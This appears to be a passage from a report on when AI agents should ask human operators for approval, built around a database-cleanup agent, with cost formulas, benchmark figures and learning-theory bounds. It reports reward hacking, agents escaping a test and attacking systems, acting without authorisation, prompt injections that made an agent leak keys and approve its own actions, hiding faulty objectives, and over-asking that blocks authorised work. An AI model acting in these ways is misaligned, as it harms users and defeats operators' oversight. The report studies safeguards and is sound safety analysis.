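Mistakes also build on one another. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that an unverified assumption early in a task becomes the basis for later steps, and that an early irreversible action limits which corrections remain possible. If the database agent wrongly decides that a table is a duplicate, it may redirect other programs to the supposed original, then delete the table and its backups, all of which would be reasonable if the table really were a duplicate.

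An agent that can ask an operator has another way to learn, but this alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, even an agent whose operator is never wrong must, in the worst case, either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

### When the agent's work changes the cases it meets

An agent's work can make its earlier test results invalid, even if neither the agent nor the people around it change, because the work alters the mix of cases that remain. Suppose the company starts with 10,000 old tables that all look disposable, but 100 of them (1%) are valuable. Once the agent has deleted 9,000 worthless tables, the valuable ones make up 10% of what is left. If the agent still mistakes the same fraction of valuable tables for rubbish, each further deletion is about ten times as likely to be one that the company regrets.

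People change their behavior in response to AI systems, however. Taylor and colleagues imagine a classifier that can tell Soviet tanks from American ones until the Soviets hear about it and begin disguising theirs. Spammers already rewrite their messages to get past spam filters. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

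This can happen without anyone being hostile. Drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so the million clean miles no longer reflect current traffic. At the database company, staff may stop keeping their own copies of files because the agent makes backups, so the same mistake does more damage in the second year than in the first.

Dalrymple and colleagues think designers should assume that using powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. A guarantee based on tests should therefore expire, presumably sooner for a more autonomous agent, which can change more of its surroundings before anyone checks.

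### Plans that the designers did not foresee

More capable systems usually make fewer ordinary mistakes, but they can be more prone to reward hacking. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a program that plays a video game for points and exploits a scoring glitch that a weaker program might never have found.

The database agent could do something similar if the company rewarded it for reducing the number of malformed entries. A weak agent would correct the entries one by one. A stronger one might discover that deleting the affected rows brings the number to zero, and the database would then pass an automatic check for malformed entries.

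Failures like this fit poorly into the calculation with p, because the formula treats errors as accidents, whereas an optimiser searches for whatever scores best. A loophole that random testing would find once in a million attempts might be the first thing a capable agent finds. Taylor and colleagues also note that a system that knew its objective was faulty would have a reason to hide the fault, because it would probably fail to achieve its current objective if the programmers corrected that objective.

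The AI evaluation organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also mentions agents that accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Better models do not seem to solve this problem automatically. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite an evaluation of fourteen models over eighteen months, in which agents became substantially more accurate but still acted without the required authorisation.

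### The claim that nobody can control advanced AI

Yampolskiy (2020) draws a much stronger conclusion in *On Controllability of AI*, arguing that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can hope at best for "Safer AI", not AI that is 100% safe. By control he means that humanity remains safely in charge while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that partial safety is worthless when extinction is possible.

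Yampolskiy chose the case of a self-improving superintelligence because a solution to it should also handle easier cases. But a proof that nobody can control such a system would leave open whether a company can control a database agent with fixed permissions. Yampolskiy accepts that people can verify and fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, and he leaves the cases in between, which include all of today's agents, to future work.

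He also stresses that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable. This is a good reason for caution, but not evidence that the problem is unsolvable. He himself quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone might think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

Engineers can choose to build only systems whose safety they can verify and reject the rest, although they then give up whatever the rejected designs could have done. A common argument that safety guarantees are impossible relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a particular way. The theorem does not rule out this approach, because engineers do not have to judge every possible program.

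The demand for perfect safety makes more sense given how errors accumulate. A constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63% over a century. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens stays below 2%. Lasting safety therefore requires the risk to keep falling quickly, though no single year has to be perfectly safe.

### The dispute over provable safety

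Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of the most dangerous AI systems to provide safety guarantees that do not depend mainly on tests. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped reduce the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier uses the model to check that the system meets the specification. For the database agent, the world model might cover tables, backups and the programs that use them. The specification might require at least one restorable copy of every customer record, and the verifier would reject any command that could break this rule. The result can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability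 of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable with more computing power.

A proof can cover untested cases. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described taking a neural network that had learned to add, extracting its method as ordinary code, and proving that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. He called this a toy example. Dalrymple makes a related point in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, the British research agency that funds much of this work. Cheating a proof checker is much harder for an AI system than cheating a set of tests, because a proof has to hold in every case.

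Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software aboard the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it. He thinks the bottlenecks are building an accurate model and collecting enough data to run it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biological models some proposals need are far beyond current science.

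The same objection applies to the database agent. Because the world model lists last night's backup, the verifier might prove that a restorable copy of each record remains. If the backup file is corrupt, the records are lost even though the proof was valid. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes the match between the verified model and the system as built among the factors that determine the quality of such evidence.

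Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme on the subject, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it may be enough to know that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without knowing its exact value. The database company could apply this by treating every backup that nobody has successfully restored in the past week as if it did not exist. Its model would then overlook many good backups, but its errors would mostly be on the safe side. The verifier would also block many harmless deletions.

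Ammann adds further safeguards, including a monitor that can compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. In one design, the verifier only has to show, a few steps ahead, that the backup system could still recover the situation, not that the advanced system will always behave safely. This works for a power grid that can return to a stable state, but it helps little once the only copy of a database table is gone.

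A safety guarantee holds only if the model behind it is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* overlooked this when arguing that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The same commenter called it "risible" to expect useful models of this kind. A harder question, raised in another comment, is how anyone could build such a model of human psychology.

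Ammann concedes part of this. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do, and she does not promise "100% safety". The second limit matters for agents that ask for approval, because their safety depends on what the operator does. A verifier could prove that no deletion reaches the live database without the operator's approval, but not that the operator was right to approve it.

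Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems together with Tegmark, commented under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points. He drew a different conclusion, partly because he expects much more powerful adversaries and more mathematically sophisticated AI within a decade.

Developments since then partly support both sides. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that AI has advanced faster than ARIA expected, while timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. The agency moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for modelling and verification, and now focuses first on cybersecurity, where formal proof has a record of success. Verified software such as seL4, a small operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks by testers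 on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

Ammann expects AI to take over much of the work of finding proofs, leaving people to check the specifications and assumptions. Dickson saw the main difficulty in roughly the same place. For now, provable safety looks realistic for well-defined software barriers but speculative for an AI system's effects on the wider world. Such barriers would still be useful, since one in front of PocketOS's production database could have stopped the deletion whatever the agent decided.

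### What a pause removes and what it leaves

Asking first helps most with irreversible actions. The operator can tell the agent that the accountant needs the table, so the agent doesn't have to learn it from her complaint in April. This works only if the operator knows about the accountant or takes the time to find out.

Errors still accumulate, but more slowly. If the agent errs once in 10,000 risky actions and the operator catches 90% of the errors, the yearly chance of a disaster falls from 31% to about 3.6%. To reduce it to 1%, the operator would have to catch more than 97% of the errors.

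Pauses enforced by software also let some harmful actions through. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested such pauses on seven model families in 144 scenarios. The pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions, while 75% to 92% of the authorised scenarios remained usable. These results are preliminary, and the scenarios are not a sample of ordinary work. But if a 91% rate held for a database agent that got one risky action in fifty wrong, six or seven of its 73 harmful actions a year would get through.

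When circumstances change, pausing to ask the operator helps if the agent does it at the right time. For example, an operator who has heard about a merger can correct an agent whose training predates it. But an agent that decides for itself when to ask may not notice the change, so a fixed rule, such as asking before every deletion, is safer here, though slower.

Pausing for operators' approval protects least against plans that nobody foresaw. Operators can refuse a bad plan only if they recognise that it is bad, and Taylor and colleagues point out that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. For example, a program that writes novels might plagiarise one, and even a reader much more intelligent than the program might not notice.

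The company's promise to its customers therefore has to cover the agent and the operator together. The company could promise that the chance of permanently losing data in a year is below 4% if the backups work, every risky action goes through the approval step, the agent errs at most once in 10,000 such actions, and the operator stops at least 90% of the errors. Formal proof could support the approval condition. The company would have to keep checking the other three, and the operator's catch rate is probably the most likely to fall unnoticed.

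## Deciding which actions to put to an operator

A promise that the agent will rarely lose data holds only if its risky actions reach the approval step, so the designer has to decide which actions count as risky. Each request adds a burden, and it prevents harm only if the operator notices the problem. The designer therefore has to compare that burden with the harm the request is expected to prevent.

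### When a request is worth its cost

Suppose an action has a chance p of causing harm, and the harm would cost the company L. If the action turns out to be harmless, it is worth B. An agent that acts without asking gains, on average,

(1 − p)B − pL

A request costs c in the operator's time and in delay. The operator stops a harmful action with probability h (the catch rate) and refuses a harmless one with probability f (the false alarm rate). An agent that asks therefore gains, on average,

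(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − h)L − c

Asking is better than acting alone when

p·h·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the average loss the operator prevents. The right side is the burden of the request plus the value of the good work the operator blocks by mistake.

Suppose losing a table costs $100,000, a request costs $5, and the operator never refuses a harmless action. If the operator catches 90% of harmful actions, the agent should ask whenever the chance of harm is above about 1 in 18,000. With an error rate of one in fifty, the database agent's ten high-risk actions a day are far above that threshold, and each $5 request prevents an average loss of $1,800. For a chore with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the same request would prevent an average loss of nine cents.

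If the operator catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, a rate from an experiment discussed later, the threshold rises to about 1 in 2,700. By this calculation, the agent should ask less often when its operator is worse at reviewing, but poor reviewing is a reason to improve the review before giving the agent more freedom.

False alarms also raise the risk threshold for asking the operator. If a typical action is worth $100 and the operator wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones, each request costs about $10 in total, and the agent should ask only when the probability of harm is above about 1 in 9,000.

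Eric Horvitz described a version of this comparison in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), using a program that read a person's email and offered to schedule meetings. The program estimated how likely the person was to want help, then acted, asked or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value.

Doing nothing is an option for the database agent as well. Even after review, an action with a one-in-fifty chance of harm carries an expected loss of $200, because the operator misses a tenth of the harmful ones. With the 5% false alarm rate, the action is worth proposing only if it would bring the company more than about $220. Deleting records that the law requires the company to erase is probably worth that much, but tidying up an old table may not be.

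The agent can also reduce L, for example by copying a table before deleting it. A mistake might then cost $100 in staff time instead of $100,000, and a request would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm is above 1 in 18. If the copy can be restored, the agent could make deletions with a 1 in 50 chance of harm without asking.

### Where the rule breaks down

The probability p is the hardest quantity to estimate. An agent using the 1-in-18,000 threshold would have to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 50,000, and rates that low are very hard to measure. The agent can also misjudge what it is acting on. If it mistakes last year's invoices for scratch work, it will estimate p as near zero and delete them without asking.

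The rule is also useless if L is infinite, as some people would say of human extinction. Any chance of harm above zero would then justify a request. But a fallible operator might still approve a harmful action, so the expected loss would remain infinite even with a request, and under the rule the system would never take the action.

The cost of a request also varies. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) proposes that engineers set thresholds in advance for when an agent acts, reflects further or hands over to a person. The paper's score rises by about 16% with each recent prompt, and also when people respond slowly or refuse. If the cost of a request to the database operator grew at that rate from $5, it would reach about $22 after ten requests, and the threshold for asking would rise to about 1 in 4,000.

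The 16% default comes from psychological theory, not measurement, and most of the evidence for the scheme comes from simulation. When Almohammadi and colleagues applied it to recorded runs of seven language models, it improved refusal of harmful tasks only for the two models that already refused most such tasks.

Finally, the rule minimises average cost but does not keep risk below a fixed limit. Suppose each of the 990 daily chores has a 1-in-20,000 chance of destroying a table. Under the rule, the agent should not ask about any of them, because the requests would cost $4,950 a day and save about $4,460. The company would then lose about five tables in 100 days. If it had promised customers a yearly risk below 4%, it would need the agent to ask more often or, better, make the chores safer.

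### Lists of actions and a model's judgment

Designers rarely have reliable numbers for the formula, so real systems approximate it with a list of actions that always need approval, a model's judgment of each case, or both.

The database agent's list of actions that need approval might include every command that drops a table. Software outside the agent can enforce the list each time, and no argument or malicious instruction in the agent's context can change it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian think policy should define what counts as high-impact and tie the definition to particular tools, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive.

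But lists are crude. This one would stop the agent from dropping a temporary table it created a minute ago, and would miss a script called "tidy" that erases customer records. Someone also has to write a rule for every tool, which is manageable for a few tools but becomes a governance problem for a company with hundreds.

A model can take the context into account, but its judgment varies. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested enforced pauses in 144 scenarios, which also show how models behave without the pauses. In 120 scenarios, the agent lacked something it needed, such as a required detail, confirmation of the system's current state, or permission. In the other 24, the user had supplied what the agent needed.

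When left to their own judgment, the seven models stopped in 51% to 80% of the hazardous scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, stopped least often but completed 22 of the 24 authorised tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped in 62% of the hazardous scenarios and completed only 7 of the 24 tasks.

Written instructions about when to pause made every model stop more often, but their effect on the completion of authorised tasks varied widely. GPT-4o completed 19 of these tasks without the instructions and one with them, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models improved on both measures.

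The enforced version combined fixed checks with a separate model that judged whether the user had given permission. It stopped the most hazardous actions for all seven models, and for six of them it also let more authorised work through than the model's own judgment did. With only 24 authorised tasks, one task changes the completion rate by four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little, but the large drop for GPT-4o is harder to dismiss.

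### Magentic-UI's action guard

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines the two methods. The prototype browses the web, runs code and works with files. The developer assigns each type of action to one of three reversibility classes. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the system asks the user. Scrolling down a page is always reversible, so the system goes ahead. Clicking a button may be irreversible because it could open a menu or place an order, so a language model decides whether to ask.

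This model, the judge, is given the proposed action and the history of the task. It must request approval if the action could affect safety, security, privacy or important data, significantly affect other people, or be hard to undo. It should also request approval when unsure. Its instructions are not entirely consistent, since they list creating files without approval among the examples that require a request and creating files among those that do not.

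For the database agent, the developer would class dropping a table as "always" irreversible, reading a log as "never", and running a maintenance script as "maybe". Because the developer classifies types of action rather than individual actions, the agent would ask the operator needlessly before dropping tables that have good backups. Moving deletions to the "maybe" class avoids this only if the judge knows whether a backup exists.

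Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 24 attacks, including fake browser updates, requests to read private keys, and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). None succeeded with the default settings, but the action guard was only one of several defences. In one scenario the agent, apparently without asking, printed its environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. It leaked nothing because the researchers had isolated it in a container that held no sensitive keys.

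With the defences off, an agent running on GPT-4o still resisted the fake updates and similar tricks, but prompt injections got it to send out private keys and create new credentials. In one case it logged into its own web interface to approve its own actions. The approval step therefore has to be out of the agent's reach, however well the system chooses which actions to put to an operator.

The researchers also watched 12 people use the system for an hour on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but people generally wanted to approve payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after asking for the change themselves. Two others would have accepted some unnecessary approval requests to be sure of not missing an important decision.

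Four participants wanted to be able to suggest a different action, as well as approve or reject the proposed one. The formula omits this benefit because it includes only the operator's ability to stop an action. Asking an operator who can reply "archive the table instead" may be worthwhile even when the proposed action is safe.

The study does not show how often the judge lets a harmful action through or stops a harmless one in ordinary use. Without those rates, a company that copies the design cannot calculate how much protection it gives.

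### How often models ask when they should

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, contain more direct figures. The *Operator System Card* (2025) covers the company's web-browsing agent, Operator (a product name, unrelated to the human operators in this report). In 100 trial tasks without safeguards, the agent made 13 harmful mistakes. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five could not be fully undone or might have had serious consequences. In one case the agent emailed the wrong person, and in another it set a medication reminder for the wrong date.

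OpenAI then trained the agent to ask before actions such as buying something, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but this seems to assume that users spot nearly every mistake they are asked about. If the agent asked 92% of the time and users caught 90% of those mistakes, confirmations would stop about 83% of all mistakes.

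The next product, ChatGPT agent, did about as well. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it asked in 91.0% of relevant cases, though the company considers this an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many good responses as failures. Among the most serious actions, it asked before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes, and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

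Newer models had similar scores a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores of 93% to 94% for general confirmations and at least 98% for financial transactions and high-stakes messages. The comparison is loose because the tests may have changed, but it suggests that models reliably recognise obvious cases such as payments, and that most remaining errors concern less clear-cut actions.

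Deleting or overwriting data is one of the harder cases. In one test, testers added a user's changes to the files the model was working on. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, scored 83% on not overwriting those changes, slightly below its predecessor's 88%. It scored only 44% on both preserving the changes and completing the task correctly. A database agent built on such a model would need an enforced check before changing anything someone else had edited.

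These figures cover only failures to ask. An agent that asked about everything would score 100%, so the figures mean little without a false alarm rate. OpenAI also tests for unnecessary requests for confirmation, which it rather oddly groups with deceptive behaviour.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to measuring what written rules add to a model's own judgment. OpenAI gave four models tasks in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Each model did the tasks with and without a written policy on when to ask for approval, and OpenAI counted outcomes that the user had not authorised or intended.

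| Model | All unintended outcomes, own judgment | With written policy | Unauthorised transactions, own judgment | With written policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy more than halved the overall rate for the three older models but made little difference to Astra, whose judgment without the policy was already better than theirs with it. The policy prevented every destructive action by the older models in this test, and Astra took none with or without it. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the rates are not estimates of failure in ordinary work. But a 3% rate in difficult cases is a good reason to keep enforced checks even for the best of these models.

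### Developers' written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave. Under the September 2025 version of the Model Spec, an agent should stay within a scope agreed with its user, which covers the subgoals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must check in. So an agent with permission to archive old database tables should not start reorganising the live ones, even if that would also save space.

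The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 puts more weight on timing. Claude should be especially careful with destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. But waiting is a serious drawback in long tasks, so Claude should also look for ways to keep its choices reversible and continue with other work while a question is open. This advice is close to the formula, with L high for destructive actions and c high in long tasks, but the model has to estimate both.

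More specific rules usually go in a model's instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to follow both a platform-wide policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that each developer can adjust. The company can quickly change the wording if it discovers a problem. OpenAI also lets businesses using Astra require approval before consequential actions and restrict which websites and applications the agent can use.

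A rule can also forbid an action entirely. At launch, Operator refused to trade stocks or make bank transfers even if the user would have approved. That makes sense when the risk remaining after approval outweighs the benefit.

Developers can also train models on the rules themselves. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) adapted Claude's constitution and had a model use the adapted version to write its own practice dilemmas. The dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether the agent had authorisation. After training, the model's rate of unethical actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8% in a test with an email agent facing replacement. That test measures behaviour such as blackmail and leaking, so it provides little evidence about whether the model would pause before an ordinary deletion.

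### Harmless steps that add up

All these methods can fail when they consider only one action at a time. Suppose the database agent cuts the time the company keeps backups from 90 days to seven, to save space. Some weeks later it moves a rarely used table to a scratch area, which it can undo in a second. An old maintenance script that runs every Sunday empties the scratch area, and a week later the last backup containing the table expires. The table is now permanently lost, even though the agent never deleted anything and each of its actions was reversible at the time.

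Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite research that traces such failures to steps that never check whether the previous step succeeded. An agent can also get around a list by involving someone else. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to send emails and uses one to persuade a person to do something the agent isn't allowed to do.

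*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a version of this problem in a model built for long tasks. Limited use inside the company revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and restored it after adding monitoring of the model's whole course of action.

A practical remedy is for the database agent to ask before any step that removes a way of undoing later mistakes. Shortening the backup period would then need approval, because although the agent can change the setting back, doing so does not restore backups that have already expired. The company could also have the agent submit its whole plan, so that the operator sees the backup change alongside the table move. This only works if the plan is complete, and the agent and the operator might both forget the Sunday script.

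### Side effects hidden in an approved request

An operator can also approve a request that does more than it appears to. Suppose the agent asks to delete 200 inactive customers, and the operator agrees. If the database is set to delete linked records automatically, as many can be, the command also erases 40,000 invoices. The agent may have described its intention honestly, but the description the operator approved did not cover everything the command would do.

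Agents can do more than a user requested or an operator approved. Microsoft's AI red team, which tests systems by attacking them, lists a failure in which a user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record and the agent deletes the whole table. Mozannar and colleagues also found that their agents often did more within a step than the plan described, so an operator who approves a plan can't be sure what the agent will do.

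A request for approval should state the exact action and its main consequences. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend this instead of a vague "are you sure?", but the guard model in their experiment accepted permission given at any point in the conversation. A user who agreed to one deletion in the morning might therefore appear to have authorised a different one in the afternoon. Approvals are safer if each one covers a single command and expires after use.

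The database can show how many records a deletion would affect, so the operator does not have to rely on the agent's account. It can run the deletion as a transaction, a group of changes that it can cancel as a whole, and count the affected rows in every table before making anything permanent. The approval request would then show 200 customers and 40,000 invoices. If the count changed between approval and execution, the software would cancel the deletion and request approval again.

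## Building an agent that notices when it does not know

A database can show how many invoices a deletion would erase, but not whether anyone will need them. An agent can sometimes infer that from earlier cases. When those cases don't settle the question, the agent should ask a human operator, so it needs a way to recognize when they don't. Taylor and colleagues call this problem inductive ambiguity identification.

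They illustrate it with an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so it had learned to measure brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them of a similar case in his laboratory, where a program identified types of bugs by the size of the bubbles on their microscope slides, because his team had made the slides for different types on different days. In both stories, two explanations fitted the training data equally well. A better system would have noticed that it had never seen a Soviet tank under clouds, and asked about the first one it saw.

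Neural networks do not detect their own uncertainty by default. Taylor and colleagues described them in 2016 as notoriously overconfident, so a network's own confidence is a poor guide to when it should ask a human operator.

### Asking when the remaining explanations disagree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) treats the problem as a game. A learner sees a series of cases, possibly in the hardest possible order. For each case, it either answers or admits that it does not know, and after an admission it sees the right answer. The learner loses if even one answer is wrong by more than a small amount ε. It must keep its chance of losing below δ, and its number of admissions must stay below a fixed limit however long the game lasts.

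A learner can avoid mistakes while asking a limited number of questions if it starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of them is correct, and the answers it receives contain no errors. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If they all agree about a new case, it gives their answer; otherwise it asks and removes the hypotheses that were wrong. Each question removes at least one hypothesis, because conflicting hypotheses can't all be right. A learner that starts with |H| hypotheses asks at most |H| − 1 times.

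Suppose the database agent has to learn which old tables to keep, and three features might matter: whether a program read the table this month, whether it holds financial records, and whether it has a named owner. Each feature either counts as a reason to keep a table or doesn't, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. Suppose the company wants to keep any table with at least one of these features.

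In the worst case, the first table has all three features. Seven rules require keeping it, and one, the rule that no feature matters, requires deleting it. The agent asks, and the operator says to keep it, which removes only that one rule. The next three tables have two features each, and the three after that have one each. Each answer removes one more rule, so after seven requests only the correct rule is left, and the agent never has to ask again. If the tables with one feature had come first, three requests would have been enough, because the first answer would have removed four rules.

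An agent that picked its own questions, an approach called active learning, could ask about the informative tables first. But *Reliable prediction*, an online essay on predicting human answers, notes that active learners may ask people "weird" questions instead of informative ones. For example, the database agent might invent a table with a combination of features that no real table has, and the operator's answer would then mean very little.

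An agent that never guesses may also have to ask a very large number of questions. With 20 features instead of three, there are 1,048,576 rules, and in the worst order the agent would ask 1,048,575 times. Li and colleagues point out that a learner that may guess does far better on rules of this form. If the agent kept every table it was unsure about, it would reach the correct rule after at most 21 mistakes. Each mistake would leave a useless table in place, which does little harm, although somebody would have to tell the agent about the mistake. So when one of the two possible errors does little harm, a cautious default can replace most of the questions.

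The numbers also rise if the operator's answers are noisy, since one answer can then no longer rule out a hypothesis. To estimate a single probability to within ε, with a chance δ of being wrong, the method that Li and colleagues describe uses

(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

answers. If the agent wants to know how often a certain type of table turns out to be needed, to within five percentage points and with 99% confidence, that comes to about 1,060 answers. To get within one percentage point it needs about 26,500.

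### When the correct rule is not on the list

Suppose a court has ordered the company to preserve a particular table. No program has read it this month, it holds no financial records and it has no owner. All eight rules call for deleting it, so the agent finds no ambiguity and deletes it without asking, possibly on its first day. The limit of seven requests makes matters worse because it still holds when the correct rule is not among the eight, so the agent stops asking whether or not it has learned the right thing.

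Questions about other tables will not reveal that the true rule is missing from the agent's list either. The agent asks only when some rules require keeping a table and others require deleting it, so at least one rule survives whichever answer it gets. If more than two answers were possible, the operator's answer might contradict every remaining rule, and the agent would then know that the true rule was not on its list. Li and colleagues left open the problem of adapting their method to a list that does not contain the true rule.

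That is normal in practice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* explains that an agent's hypotheses have to fit inside its head, and the universe is too large to fit there. Taylor and colleagues mention a version of the method that tolerates some mismatch between the list and the world, but even for simple linear rules, the number of requests it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features.

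The MIRI talk proposes a weaker condition, called a grain of truth. Let P(f) be the probability that a rule f really deserves and Q(f) the probability that the agent gives it. The agent may be wrong about these probabilities as long as, for every rule,

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

With k = 100, the agent must give a probability of at least 0.5% to a rule that deserves 50%, so it can badly underrate the truth but not exclude it. Early results suggested that a learner that meets this condition could avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some simple settings. This would not have saved the preserved table, because the agent gave the relevant rule a probability of zero, which is too low for any value of k.

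### Asking when a case is unfamiliar

An agent can also ask because a case is unlike any the operator has ruled on before, regardless of what the agent's hypotheses predict. Plaut and colleagues based their 2024 method on this idea, for settings where a mistake can be permanent and the agent therefore cannot learn by trial and error.

In this model, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks the operator, who shows which action they would take. Each action y has some chance μ(x, y) of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never sees. The agent's regret is the operator's chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, minus the agent's own. A regret of 0.02 means the agent is two percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe than the operator would be.

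Their proof that an agent must in general either ask constantly or almost certainly fail adds up many tiny risks. For example, the possible situations might lie along a line cut into 10,000 short stretches. In each stretch, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe of at most one in 20,000. Learning the safe action in one stretch doesn't help the agent identify it in any other, so an agent that asks only 100 times has to guess in almost every stretch. Over a million decisions, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below one in 200,000, although an operator who knew the safe actions would never fail.

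The model already lets the agent learn something from similar situations, through an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, but this is not enough to prevent the failure. If π(x) is the action the operator would take in situation x, then for any other situation x′

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Copying what the operator did in a similar situation adds only a little risk. That risk grows with the distance between the two situations, at a rate set by the constant L.

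To avoid the impossibility result, Plaut and colleagues also assume that the operator's fixed policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes are not permanent. The agent keeps mistakes rare by choosing actions with a weighted set of candidate policies, which it corrects by asking the operator at random from time to time. To keep each mistake small, it then looks for a similar past situation in which the operator took the chosen action, and asks if none is close enough.

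Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem gives these rates for situations that take n numbers to describe:

- expected regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))
- requests: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The regret is the total extra risk over the whole run. It shrinks towards zero as T grows because the designer makes the agent more cautious for longer runs. The share of steps on which the agent asks also shrinks towards zero, but often very slowly. For a million decisions, the formula gives 100,000 requests (10%) if one number describes each situation, and about 720,000 (72%) if it takes ten numbers.

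An agent could avoid most disasters by doing nothing useful, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for getting work done. It starts the agent and the operator from the same point, lets each follow its own path, and compares the total reward that each collects. This is stricter than the usual comparison, which checks only whether the agent does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Under the usual comparison, an agent that wrecks a database can still score perfectly afterwards, because the lost reward isn't counted against it.

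They prove that a method with a small enough total risk of catastrophe also earns nearly as much as the operator. If the extra risk over T steps is at most R, the lost reward is at most (T + 1) × R. Both the lost reward and the number of requests then grow no faster than

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

again leaving out constants and logarithms. For a million decisions, this gives about 32,000 requests if one number describes a situation and about 534,000 if it takes ten. With ten numbers, the share of requests would fall to 10% only after 10²² decisions, which would take the database agent far longer than the universe has existed. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than asking every time when n is large. They suggest giving the agent some data at the start, so that it does not have to ask its way through every region of possible situations.

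The theorems in both papers allow for a mediocre operator, because they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the operator. They give no reason to expect the agent to do better, since it learns from the operator's choices and never uses the rewards.

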